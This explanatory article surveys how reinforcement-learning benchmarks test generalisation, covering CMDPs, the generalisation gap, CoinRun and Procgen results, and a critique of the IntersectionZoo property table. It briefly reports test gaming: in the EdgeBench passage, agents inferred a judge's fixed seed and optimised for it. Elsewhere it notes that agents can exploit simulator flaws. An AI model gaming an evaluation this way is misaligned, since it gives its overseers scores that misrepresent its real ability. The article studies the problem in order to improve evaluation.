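# What a benchmark needs to measure generalisation in reinforcement learning, and how existing suites compare

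## What does generalisation mean in reinforcement learning, and how is it tested?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or a real machine, and receives numerical rewards for the results. An agent generalises if it performs well in versions of a task that it did not train on. For example, a robot that learned to walk on a laboratory floor has generalised if it can also walk on gravel.

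For a long time researchers seldom measured generalisation, because they trained and tested agents in the same environment. To measure it, they need to define precisely what a "version of a task" is.

### Decision processes

An agent might, for example, control a motorised cart that has to carry goods along a straight track and stop on a mark. One trip is an episode. At each time step the agent receives the cart's position and speed and chooses how hard to push. It gets ten points if the cart is standing on the mark when time runs out, and none otherwise. The load and the track surface change between episodes.

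The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S (here, positions and speeds), a set of actions A (pushes), a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle those probabilities, so that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction. A policy π is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action. Its return in an episode is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

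G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

The agent often does not receive the full state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it instead receives an observation o = φ(s), and different states can produce the same observation. If the cart's speedometer breaks, a single position reading doesn't show whether the cart is moving, but two consecutive readings do. The history of observations and actions can generally substitute for the missing state, so agents for such problems usually have some form of memory.

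### Contexts

Let m be the mass of the cart with its load, μ the friction coefficient of the track and g the acceleration due to gravity. When the cart rolls forward under a push u, its acceleration is

a = u/m − μg

The values of m and μ stay the same for the whole trip, yet they determine what every push does. Together they are the context, c = (μ, m). *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) named the model for such cases the contextual Markov decision process (CMDP). A CMDP is a family of MDPs that share states and actions, with a function that assigns each context its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. The paper's motivating example is a website, where a visitor's age, location and device affect how the visitor responds to a page but don't change during the visit.

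Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent form that makes the context part of the state. The full state is a pair (x, c), where x is the underlying state, such as position and speed, and c is the context. At the start of each episode, c is drawn from the context distribution p(c), then x is drawn from a distribution that may depend on c. The transition function keeps c fixed until the episode ends. Everything except the set of actions may depend on the context, including the rewards and what the agent observes. Randomness within an episode, such as a wheel slipping on one step, does not count as context, even if a simulator generates it from a random seed that the researcher could hold constant.

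The definition leaves open whether the agent sees the context. The cart could have a scale and a friction sensor and pass both readings to the agent. Without them, the context is hidden and the problem is a POMDP, even with perfect readings of position and speed. A policy with memory, unlike one without, could then work out m and μ from the equation above after two pushes of different strength. There are cases in between. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grid world called Four Rooms, where the context consists of the agent's starting square, the goal and the positions of the doorways. The agent receives only a picture of the whole grid, which shows the doorways and the goal. The starting square stops mattering once the agent has moved, so nothing relevant is missing.

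If the contexts are visible and few, generalisation is not much of a problem because, as Hallak and colleagues point out, one can learn a separate model for each. It becomes difficult when the agent has to act in a context it has never encountered.

### Zero-shot policy transfer

Write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c. For a set of contexts C, let J(π, C) be the average over that set, weighted by the context distribution:

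J(π, C) = Σ p(c) J(π, c) / Σ p(c), with both sums over the contexts in C

A zero-shot policy transfer problem consists of a CMDP, a set of training contexts C_train and a set of test contexts C_test. The learning algorithm may interact only with the training contexts, for a limited number of steps or episodes. The aim is to find the policy with the highest J(π, C_test).

"Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice episodes in the test context. Transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning also change the environment between training and testing, but, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, they typically give the agent several episodes in the test context to adjust. In zero-shot transfer, the agent may still adapt within the episode being scored. For example, a policy with memory may give the cart a few trial pushes and then change its braking. Kirk and colleagues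 defend the restriction by arguing that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, needed too much experience and was too unsafe to learn from scratch in the real world. A policy therefore had to be reasonably good when deployed, even if it went on learning afterwards.

Definitions differ on how the training and test sets should relate. Weltevrede and colleagues require them to be disjoint and to come from the same distribution. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues allow any two subsets, so a test may be in-distribution (new draws of friction and load from the range used in training) or out-of-distribution (for example, ice after training on concrete and gravel).

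### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of failure to generalise is the generalisation gap:

Gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

Suppose three cart agents each make many trips in three training contexts and three test contexts. These are invented average returns, out of ten:

| Agent | Training contexts | Mean | Test contexts | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 8 | 9 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 3 |
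| B | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 6, 5.5, 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Random pushes | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Judged by the gap alone, the agent that pushes at random is the best of the three. Its policy was fixed before the contexts were drawn, and any such policy has the same expected return on the training and test sets if both come from the same distribution. Its expected gap is therefore zero, however badly it performs. A trained policy can have a nonzero expected gap only because its parameters depend on which contexts were in the training set, and the gap measures the effect of that dependence.

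The same thing happens in real benchmarks. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, ran a uniformly random policy on training and held-out levels of eight games from Procgen, a suite of video games that generate their own levels. The random policy's gaps ranged from −0.34 to +0.39 points. Trained agents in one of the games, CoinRun, had an average gap of just 0.02, but they earned only 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on held-out ones. Random play earned 3.28 on the held-out levels, and a perfect agent would earn 10. In another game, Heist, Keshari made trained agents always take their most probable action. They scored 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on held-out levels, a modest gap of 0.71, but both scores were far below what random play achieved. Keshari advises measuring the random policy's return on both sets of levels, which takes minutes, and reporting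 it next to every gap.

A gap can also mislead when the test contexts are easier than the training contexts, because it then shrinks or turns negative although the agent has not generalised any better. A method can also reduce the gap just by making the agent perform worse in training. Finally, subtracting one score from the other makes sense only if a point means the same thing in every context. The scale of the rewards in an MDP is arbitrary, so giving a thousand points for a delivery instead of ten leaves the best policy unchanged. If heavy loads earn more points than light ones, a difference between two averages partly reflects the reward scale. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a study of drone racing, rejects raw reward as a measure for this reason. It scores each unseen track by whether the drone finished, multiplied by how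 well it flew.

Kirk and colleagues nevertheless see some use for the generalisation gap. Someone deploying a policy in a new setting might prefer agent B to agent A, because B's training performance better predicts how it will perform there. That seems right when an unexpected drop in performance would do more harm than a mediocre average. For most purposes test return is the first number to look at, and they recommend the gap only as a supplement.

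### What makes up a benchmark

Kirk and colleagues define a benchmark as an environment (a CMDP) combined with an evaluation protocol. The protocol specifies the training contexts, the test contexts, any limits on how the algorithm may sample from the training set, and how much experience it may collect. The cart simulator could support many benchmarks. One might allow a million training steps on fifty random pairs of friction and load, then test on new pairs. Another might train on a single pair and test on all of them. An agent could do well on one and fail on the other, so "generalises on the cart task" has no definite meaning without a stated protocol.

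In the standard Procgen protocol, an agent trains for up to 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. The context is a level seed, a number from which the game builds the whole level, whereas the cart simulator lets the researcher set friction and load directly.

Procgen also illustrates an ambiguity in the word "generalisation", which can describe a learning algorithm or a trained agent. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers typically demonstrate an algorithm's generality by showing that it learns well in many different environments of a suite. An algorithm that learns fifty Atari games, with a fresh agent for each, is general in this sense. But each agent may have encountered only its own training game, so the result does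 not show whether any of them could handle a change to that game. In Procgen each game is a separate CMDP, so the average score across games reflects the algorithm's breadth, while the comparison of training and test levels within a game reflects generalisation across versions of a task. The subject here is generalisation across versions of one task, such as whether the cart agent can handle a new floor, rather than across different tasks.

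### Evaluation overfitting

The case against testing on the training environment is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines evaluation overfitting as good performance in an evaluation without good performance across the conditions it is supposed to represent. The paper's extreme example is Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The optimal policy is well known, so a designer could build it into an "algorithm" that learns nothing and still beats every competitor that does learn.

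A researcher can overfit to a test without cheating. With a simulator, the researcher can try unlimited settings and learn a little more from each trial about the conditions of the final test. The settings chosen this way may leave the agent with little to learn. Whiteson and colleagues distinguished this from legitimate specialisation. It is fine to tune a controller to helicopters if helicopters are the target, but not to the one wind speed used in the test.

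They proposed drawing a new environment for each trial from a distribution over environments, which is close to what the CMDP formalism now describes. To show the benefit, they took a learning method that divides each sensor's range into tiles, and so needs to know the range beforehand, and wrote a variant that discovers the range as it goes. They then built randomised versions of Mountain Car and two other classic tasks, tuned each method on 25 environments and tested it on 100 new ones. In all three tasks, the variant beat a version with one fixed range wide enough for every environment. It roughly matched a version that was given the exact range for each environment. A test on a single environment would have missed this advantage, because the designer could have looked up the range. However, the agents learned during the test trials, so the experiment was not zero-shot.

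Evaluation overfitting still occurs. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes a two-legged walking task for AI agents. In an early version, the judge used a single episode with the same random seed every time, so agents could infer the seed and optimise for it. One run scored 301.5 on the judged episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes. The task's designers then switched to several hidden seeds.

### The CoinRun experiment

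Whiteson and colleagues thought that the more familiar kind of overfitting, in which a trained model fits its particular data too closely, was usually no concern in reinforcement learning, since a simulator can always produce fresh data. This is true of fresh episodes in one fixed environment, but not when the training set is a limited number of contexts, such as a hundred levels, because running more episodes doesn't add new levels.

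In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how badly generalisation fails. They wrote CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character has to get from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward. A seed determines each level, so the supply of levels is practically endless. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, then played levels it had never seen, without further training. The team repeated the experiment five times with new training sets for each of two neural networks, the small three-layer Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN.

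Since the coin is the only reward, the scores can be read as percentages of levels completed:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN: train | Test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN: train | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
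| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks completed almost every training level but failed a third of the new ones. If they had been tested on their training levels, as was the old practice, these agents would have looked like the best in the table. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between its training and test success rates below two percentage points, and the smaller one needed 16,000.

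The smaller network's results also show why the gap should not be reported on its own. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, its gap shrank by 31 points, but its test score rose by only about 21. The other ten or so points came from a fall in its training score. For the larger network, nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from a higher test score.

These thresholds are specific to CoinRun and those two networks. Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents in random mazes where the agent sees only the patch of cells around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99.19 in training and 87.49 on new mazes, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. A benchmark designer therefore cannot assume that the number of training contexts that is enough in one game will be enough in another.

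Separating training from test contexts has since become normal practice in work on generalisation. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes the state of the art as running agents in many unseen environments and counting successes. But an unseen context can still be a weak test of generalisation. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on sets of exam-style questions. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they found no advantage from training on the test questions themselves. A model trained that way answered 74.00% of the test questions correctly, compared with 74.04% for a model trained on the training questions.

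Chen and colleagues conclude that the questions are too alike for unseen ones to reveal much about generalisation. But when they trained the same model to imitate correct answers, seeing the test questions in advance raised its score from 23.60% to 64.20%, so the result depends on the training method as well as the questions. Another of their experiments supports their doubts about the test more directly. They trained five models, each on problems of a single difficulty level, and tested all of them on every level. The average scores were nearly identical, which hid the fact that models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones.

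## Which properties should a generalisation benchmark have, and who has asked for them?

The experiments on MATH show that a benchmark needs more than unseen test contexts. Since 2020, researchers who build or survey benchmarks have published several lists of other properties it needs. The lists differ considerably, mainly because the researchers wanted to find out different things, and a few of the requirements on different lists contradict each other.

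### Four lists and the reasons behind them

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, set eight criteria for the Procgen games. They objected that agents in the older Atari games kept meeting nearly identical states, so a good score might only mean that an agent had memorised a route. Their first criterion is therefore high diversity, and they gave the level generator as much freedom as they could. Nearly all levels should be solvable, and they believe that more than 99% are. The games should run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core, come in an easy and a hard version, and mainly test visual recognition and motor control. All 16 games share the same 15 actions and produce colour images of the same size, so one training program works for all of them. The last two criteria concern exploration and memory.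 The standard games require little memory and no special exploration methods, but some have variants that require more.

Cobbe and colleagues kept the need for memory low so that it wouldn't obscure other difficulties. That choice is a defect for anyone testing whether an agent can work out a hidden context.

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, wanted more control over how tasks vary. They object that in many suites nobody knows exactly how large the variation is, and that a seed identifies a level without describing it. Their library, CARL, takes familiar tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and turns physical quantities like gravity, friction and mass into named context features. Researchers choose a distribution for each feature and decide whether the agent sees its value. They can then measure how far outside the training range a feature can go before performance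 starts to fall, as well as the average over all test levels. Benjamins and colleagues add that the variation must not defeat the purpose of the task. With negative gravity, for example, a robot would float away and never reach its goal.

In their survey, Kirk and colleagues recommend combining random generation, for variety, with factors that the researcher can set. They also recommend several test sets, each for a different type of generalisation, and protocols that allow only a few training contexts. If new samples are hard to obtain in a real application, new contexts probably are too, so a method that needs thousands of them may be useless there. They also want benchmarks to share the features of real problems that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed, which include partial observability, competing objectives and delayed sensor readings.

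Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2025), in *IntersectionZoo*, give priority to real applications. They argue that games and toy problems lack real-world complexity and may contain regularities that an agent can exploit. In SMAC, for example, a set of battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, a policy whose only input was the current time step could win a notable share of the battles. Their own benchmark is about eco-driving, in which a learned policy controls the acceleration of some of the cars approaching a traffic light to cut the emissions of all the cars there without delaying them much. The contexts come from data on 16,334 intersections in ten US cities. Jayawardana and colleagues want the context distribution to come from data because a designer can easily make a task too hard or too easy by accident. Eco-driving is difficult in short lanes, for instance, so an invented city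 with too many short lanes would exaggerate the difficulty.

### What was available at the time of the survey

Kirk and colleagues also catalogued 55 environments that could serve for tests of zero-shot generalisation. The largest groups were grid worlds (14) and continuous control tasks such as simulated robots (13). Only three were driving simulators. In 21 of the 55, a random seed determined at least part of the context. The survey also recorded what differed between contexts:

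| What varies | Environments | Environments where nothing else varies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states, including layouts | 42 | 9 |
| Observations | 29 | 10 |
| Rewards | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamics (the transition function) | 19 | 1 |

The survey attributes this pattern largely to convenience. Rearranging objects or changing their colours is easier than writing a physics engine with adjustable parameters. Varying the reward takes extra design work, because the agent needs some indication of its current goal. Only the robotics suite CausalWorld made it easy to test all four kinds of variation together.

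CARL, one of the 55, helped with the shortage of variation in dynamics but not with the shortage of variation in reward. Of the 145 context features that Benjamins and colleagues list, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward.

### The eleven properties in the IntersectionZoo comparison

Jayawardana and colleagues rated 20 benchmarks, including their own, on eleven properties. They cite the Procgen paper, the survey and the CARL paper as sources for the list. Each benchmark gets a full mark, a partial mark or none for each property. They treat the properties as equally desirable, but different claims about generalisation depend on different ones:

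| Property | What it means | Which claims need it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic task | The task comes from a real application | Claims about real use |
| Multi-agent | Several agents act in the same environment | Claims about tasks with several agents |
| Observed context features | The agent sees some features of the context, such as the length of a lane | Claims about how agents use known contexts |
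| Unobserved context features | Some features vary without the agent seeing them, such as how aggressively other drivers behave | Claims about coping with hidden contexts |
| Initialisable context distribution | Researchers can supply any context distribution they like | Claims about a particular kind or size of change |
| Varying states, observations, transitions and rewards | All four can differ between contexts | Any claim needs one of them; the others matter for claims about that kind of change |
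| Multiple objectives | The agent has to balance competing goals, such as low emissions and short journeys | Claims about tasks with competing goals |
| In-distribution testing | Test contexts come from the training distribution | Nearly any claim |
| Out-of-distribution testing | Test contexts come from a different distribution | Claims about conditions unlike those in training |
| Data-driven context distribution | The distribution comes from real-world records | Claims about average performance in real use |
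| Native support | The designers intended the benchmark for contextual reinforcement learning | None, but it saves work and makes results easier to compare |

To show that the cart agent can handle new loads, a researcher needs a simulator with adjustable loads and a set of loads held out from training. Whether the track is real or other carts are present makes no difference. To show that the agent will work well in a particular warehouse, the researcher also needs records of the loads and floors there.

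In-distribution testing comes closest to being essential. An out-of-distribution test can reveal generalisation on its own, but an in-distribution score helps to explain a failure. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the agent struggled because the new conditions were of a different kind or because it never learned to handle anything beyond its training contexts.

A single policy must be able to do well in all the contexts, given the information the agent receives. Every claim depends on this requirement, but the eleven do not include it. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example of what happens otherwise. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point only if they differ. If the agent cannot see the context, has just one move and meets both contexts equally often, no policy can average more than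 half a point. The low score would reflect the design of the test, not a failure to generalise. Procgen's solvability criterion and CARL's rule against negative gravity both address part of this problem.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

IntersectionZoo is the only benchmark with full marks for all eleven properties. Jayawardana and colleagues chose the properties, built the benchmark and awarded the marks, so this result mainly shows that they built what they thought was important. That is reasonable for a paper introducing a benchmark, but it isn't an independent ranking. The order also depends on which properties are counted. Observed features, initialisable distributions and the two kinds of testing together cover most of what a controlled experiment needs. If only these are counted, CARL, the driving simulator MetaDrive, the grid-world toolkit MiniHack and the robot-arm suite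 RLBench all tie with IntersectionZoo.

The meaning of a mark is not entirely clear either. Jayawardana and colleagues asked whether a benchmark has a property or could be repurposed to have it. These are different questions, since almost any simulator can support almost any test with enough extra programming. Some marks are also hard to reconcile with the definitions or with other sources. Google Research Football, a video game, gets a full mark for realism, while the traffic-control framework Flow gets only a partial one. Minigrid, a suite of grid worlds, gets no mark for in-distribution testing, although Kirk and colleagues report that researchers commonly test agents there on held-out seeds.

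A deeper problem is that the two columns on context features conflate what the agent can see with what the researcher can set. Jayawardana and colleagues define unobserved features as those the agent does not see, but add that these mostly provide random variation, as a seed does. In the cart simulator, the researcher could set the friction exactly and still hide it from the agent. CARL allows this, and Benjamins and colleagues ran experiments with hidden contexts, yet CARL gets no mark for unobserved features. Procgen gets a full mark, although its agents see much of the level on the screen, even if they never see the seed.

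For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to partial observability, which has no column of its own. Jayawardana and colleagues do discuss it in their text. Each car in IntersectionZoo observes its own state, the state of the cars immediately around it and the timing of the traffic light, but only part of the context. In the table, however, a benchmark can get credit for partial observability only through the column for unobserved features. A card game with fixed rules and hidden hands would get no credit there, because the hidden cards are part of the state, not the context. A benchmark could also get full credit for a hidden feature that hardly affects what the agent should do. The table doesn't show whether memory would improve the agent's score.

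### Later requests

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, ask for tasks that differ in what the agent can observe and control, whereas Procgen's games all share the same actions and image format. Their benchmark simulates heating, ventilation and air conditioning in buildings with different sensors and controls. A house has two adjustable quantities, and a medium-sized office has 36. They point out that earlier suites mostly changed physical parameters such as friction or goals such as the position of a target. Researchers who wanted to study transfer between machines with different sensors and controls often had to build their own test environments, and their results were hard to compare.

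This request goes beyond the definition of a CMDP, in which all contexts share one set of actions. Kirk and colleagues had already noted that hardly anyone studied generalisation to new actions.

Biedenkapp also questions the part of the definition that fixes the context for a whole episode. A robot that steps off a paved path onto grass meets a new friction value mid-episode, and its battery drains at a rate that depends on its actions. Biedenkapp would like agents to learn from such changing contexts, and from contexts that aren't physical quantities, such as an agent's role in a team or the traffic laws of the country a car has just entered. The existing formalism can represent changing quantities as part of the state. A benchmark would still need a new protocol for them, because a designer could no longer separate training from testing just by assigning each episode a single friction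 value.

*SpecRLBench* (2026) addresses the shortage of reward variation by giving the agent a formal specification of its task and testing it on specifications that it did not see in training. The paper acknowledges that its set of specifications is still limited. It also lists as an open problem specifications that refer to basic conditions absent from training, which are harder to satisfy than new combinations of familiar conditions.

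Other recent work focuses more on making scores interpretable. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025), which covers agents that learn by copying an expert, requires a significant change between training and evaluation and a way to debug the agent. It finds that in popular tasks such as balancing a pole, test states can be so close to the training data that an agent can perform adequately by reusing the expert's actions. The IntersectionZoo comparison would not reveal this weakness, because it records whether a benchmark supports a given kind of test but not how large the change is.

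*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) calls for numerical measures of difficulty and for the ability to present the same decision problem in different forms, such as a short list of numbers or an image. If an agent does well with the numbers but badly with the image, the problem is probably in its perception rather than its decision-making.

A known best score would also help. Benjamins and colleagues propose measuring the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return in each context. Where the best return is unknown, they train a separate specialist agent on each context and use its return instead, but the specialist may fall short of the best return. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) avoids this problem by generating tasks with explicit optimal solutions, which also let other researchers verify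 reported returns.

### Where the requirements conflict

More realistic benchmarks tend to run more slowly. Training an agent on one hard Procgen game for the standard 200 million steps took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so a single run through all 16 games takes about 384 hours. The easy version, with 25 million steps per game, takes about 48 hours for all 16. Researchers usually need several runs to average out chance, and a more detailed simulator can make each run even slower.

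Jayawardana and colleagues respond by making IntersectionZoo realistic only where it matters for their question. Road layouts, traffic volumes and emissions follow real data or industry-standard models, but the simulator is two-dimensional and gives each car a list of numbers instead of camera images. Kirk and colleagues likewise recommend visually simple environments for studying non-visual generalisation. Simplifying the visuals is sensible, but it limits the conclusions, because a policy that does well in IntersectionZoo might still fail if it had to rely on a real car's cameras.

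Realism can also make results harder for other people to judge. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that benchmarks should be well understood, since reviewers and readers have to assess the research that uses them. More of them know video games than know how to steer a balloon through the stratosphere, and the paper uses this argument to defend the Atari games. Jayawardana and colleagues try to reduce the need for specialist knowledge by doing the traffic modelling themselves, so that other researchers can concentrate on algorithms. But a researcher who doesn't understand traffic may not notice when an agent is exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

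Diversity makes failures harder to explain. When an agent fails on new Procgen levels, the layout, the obstacles and the look of the level may all have changed together. To find the cause, a researcher would have to label the levels or take the generator apart. Data-driven contexts have the same drawback. Atlanta and Salt Lake City can differ in lane lengths, slopes, traffic and weather, and if a policy trained in one city fails in the other, any of these could be the cause. But IntersectionZoo lets researchers define their own distributions, so they could investigate such a failure by changing one feature at a time. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) is fast and varies known factors, which makes failures easier to trace, but it covers only visual generalisation.

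Finally, a flexible benchmark makes it harder to agree on a standard protocol. For each factor that a researcher can set, the agent could train on one value, a few values or the full range. In the first two cases, the test could use values inside or outside the training range, so each factor has five options. The cart simulator, with two factors, would have 25 possible protocols, and a simulator with four factors would have 625. Kirk and colleagues warn that researchers may use slightly different protocols that favour different methods, and they advise everyone to state exactly which one they used.

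They also want separate scores for different kinds of generalisation, which a single standard test cannot provide. Taboga and colleagues instead fix four protocols in advance. The first changes only the goal, the second only the dynamics and the third only the set of controls. The fourth changes the type of building, which also changes the observations and actions. Results are comparable within each protocol, and the first three also show which kind of change an agent can't handle.

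## How much control over the contexts does a benchmark need?

A researcher can change the friction in the cart simulator without changing anything else. In Procgen they can only pick another seed, and levels with nearby seed numbers are not necessarily more alike than levels with distant ones.

New seeds may be enough to show that an agent can cope with new levels in general, but showing which changes it can cope with takes more control over the contexts.

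### Choosing how many contexts to train on

Seeds have no meaningful order, so a researcher can't use them to train on levels with few enemies and test on levels with many. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the only meaningful choice in a purely seed-based benchmark is the number of training contexts. The natural test set is the full range of levels, since a random sample of test seeds only estimates the average over that range.

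An agent could train on a single level and be tested on all the others, but Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that uses this protocol, probably because it is so difficult. An agent could also train on a limited set of levels, such as Procgen's 200, or on every level except a few held-out ones, as is common with Minigrid. Testing on a few held-out levels shows whether an agent has memorised its training levels, but not much else. Kirk and colleagues still think it should replace testing on the training environment as the default throughout reinforcement learning.

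Limiting the number of training contexts tests context efficiency, which is how well an agent generalises from few contexts. A controllable environment also lets the researcher choose those contexts. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) build training sets of increasing density. The smallest contains only the midpoint of a range, the next adds the two ends, and a third adds the points halfway between. They test agents separately on contexts inside the range, below it and above it. In one of their tasks, a simulated two-legged walker carries a load whose position varies. Agents trained on three fixed positions averaged 91.9 points when the position was hidden and 31.0 when they could see it. Mráz and Biedenkapp suspect that the agents overfitted to the three values.

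The extreme case is a single training context. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, point out that generalising from one context is impossible without some knowledge of how contexts are related. They assume that the dynamics and rewards change smoothly with the context and that the rates of change are available during training. An algorithm can then use an experience from the training context to estimate what would have happened in a nearby one.

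In the cart example, the acceleration is a = u/m − μg, so raising the friction by Δμ lowers the acceleration by exactly gΔμ. A straight-line estimate is only approximate for changes in mass. With a push of 6 and a starting mass of 1, the estimate of u/m is off by about 0.05 at a mass of 1.1 and by 0.2 at a mass of 1.2. Doubling the change in mass roughly quadruples the error, in line with the bounds that Chapman and colleagues prove for predicted returns. Seeds don't allow such estimates, because a small change in the seed doesn't necessarily make a small change in the level.

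Generalisation can depend on the states an agent trains from as well as the number of contexts. Weltevrede and colleagues kept the training contexts fixed and began each training episode with a period of pure exploration, so that the agent practised from states it would not normally reach. This improved test performance on several benchmarks.

### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

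A researcher who can set the factors can make a test context new in several ways. Kirk and colleagues illustrate them with a task in which friction and gravity vary. In training, one of the two ranges from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1, so they never fall below 1 together. The last column below gives the product μg, which ranges from 0.5 to 1 in training. This column is not in the survey.

| Test context (friction, gravity) | Type of test | μg |
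|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Interpolation | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | Interpolation | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Combinatorial interpolation | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | Combinatorial interpolation | 0.45 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Extrapolation | 0.1 |
| (1.1, 1.5) | Extrapolation | 1.65 |

In combinatorial interpolation, the agent has seen each value in training but not the combination. The survey also describes this type geometrically, as the region enclosed by straight lines between the training contexts. Here that region is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Neither of the survey's examples lies inside it, so the definition by values is safer.

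Combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation correspond to two abilities that linguists and machine-learning researchers distinguish in language use. Combinatorial interpolation tests systematicity, the ability to recombine familiar parts. Extrapolation tests productivity, the ability to go beyond the lengths or amounts seen in training. In a block-stacking task, a new arrangement of familiar blocks would test systematicity, and a taller tower than any in training would test productivity. Kirk and colleagues note that such tests are hard to run with seeds alone, because one can't easily confirm that a combination is new.

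They also rank the tests by likely difficulty. The easiest is a new value between familiar ones on an ordered scale, such as friction. A new combination involving a factor without a natural order, such as a colour scheme, is harder. Going beyond the range of an ordered factor is harder still, and a new category is hardest. A test also becomes harder if more factors leave their training range, or if that range was narrow. They see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate without some built-in knowledge or a way to adapt.

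The ranking is a rule of thumb, because the type of test depends on how the designer describes the context. In the cart's equation, friction and gravity matter only through their product μg. A test with friction 0.4 and gravity 1.5 counts as extrapolation in both factors, yet μg is 0.6 and the cart moves as it did in some training contexts. With friction and gravity both at 0.5, each value appeared in training, but μg is half the lowest training value, so this test is harder for the cart even though it ranks as easier.

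### How the weights decide the winner

An average score also depends on how often each context occurs. Suppose policy A scores 90 in easy contexts and 30 in hard ones, while policy B scores 70 and 60:

| Share of easy contexts | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 |
| 60% | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66 |
| 40% | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54 | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64 |

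The policies are the same in every row, but the winner changes. In a seed-based benchmark, the generator's code fixes the share of easy levels, and a researcher can't change that share without first finding out which levels are easy. If the contexts have known settings, the researcher can report a score for each and let readers apply their own weights.

Testing on a single context gives that context all the weight in the evaluation. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022), published three years before IntersectionZoo, examines how much this matters. "Traffic signal control" is underspecified in the paper's sense because the name could refer to any of hundreds of different intersections, and researchers often test on just a few.

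The study compared six controllers from an existing traffic-signal benchmark. Four used reinforcement learning and two were conventional, including one that repeated a fixed cycle with well-tuned timings. They were tested on 164 intersections, weighted by how often each kind occurs in Salt Lake City. The score was the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under an untuned fixed cycle, so lower is better and a score above 1 is worse than the untuned controller.

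IPPO, a learning method, scored a respectable 0.84 at the usual test site, a single intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany. Across the Salt Lake City intersections it scored 1.7, the worst of the six methods tested. Both conventional controllers beat all four learning methods. Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that reinforcement learning is unsuited to traffic signals.

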